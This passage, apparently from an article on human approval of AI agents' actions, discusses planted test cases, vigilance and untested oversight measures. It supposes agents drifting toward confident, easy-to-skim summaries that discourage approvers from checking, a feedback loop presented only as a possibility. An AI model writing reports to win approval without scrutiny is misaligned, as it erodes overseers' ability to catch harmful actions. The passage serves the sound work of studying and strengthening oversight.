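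Planted cases have to resemble the harm that the organisation fears. A routine-looking deletion aimed at the wrong database would test whether people check the target. A command to erase an entire disk is so obviously harmful that it would only test whether they are paying attention. Planting can also raise the catch rate, because people may look harder when harmful requests are more common. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, adding one planted case per 100 makes harmful requests about eleven times as common. If the planting stops, the catch rate may fall below the measured figure.

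There is weaker evidence that planted cases keep people alert, because of the breast-screening result and because most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed case to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. This is sensible if a single miss has no further consequences, because anyone can miss one. An approver who expects a penalty may start refusing whatever looks unusual, so the organisation should also track how many good requests people refuse.

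### Proposals without trials

Mitchell and colleagues give a longer list of measures, many of them adapted from research on other kinds of software, but they don't test whether any of these helps people supervise agents. The table lists some of the measures not covered above, with a likely weakness of each.

| Proposal | What it involves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning probes | The prompt asks what assumption the approval rests on | People may type the same answer every time |
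| Action gating | The agent needs explicit verification before a consequential step, and may offer alternatives | Software may not recognise the step as consequential |
| Tracking review time | The organisation looks for reviews that get shorter, or stay short as the actions get more complex | People may leave a prompt open while doing something else |
| Tracking requests for evidence | The organisation checks whether approvers ask for more information when the stakes rise | People may open a file without reading it |
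| Comparing agent style with fatigue | The organisation checks whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as approvers tire | Reports may change because the work has changed |

Comparing style with fatigue addresses a risk that the other measures don't. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If a tired approver accepts a fluent, confident summary without checking it, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour summaries that discourage checking, which would make the next approver's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

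They expect several measures to work better together than any one alone. This is plausible, but most of the measures take time from people who may already have too many requests. They also warn that tracking approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Cigna's spreadsheets already recorded how many claims each doctor cleared. According to ProPublica, the company sent these counts to the doctors as a monthly scorecard. It could instead have used them to find doctors who had no time to read a file.
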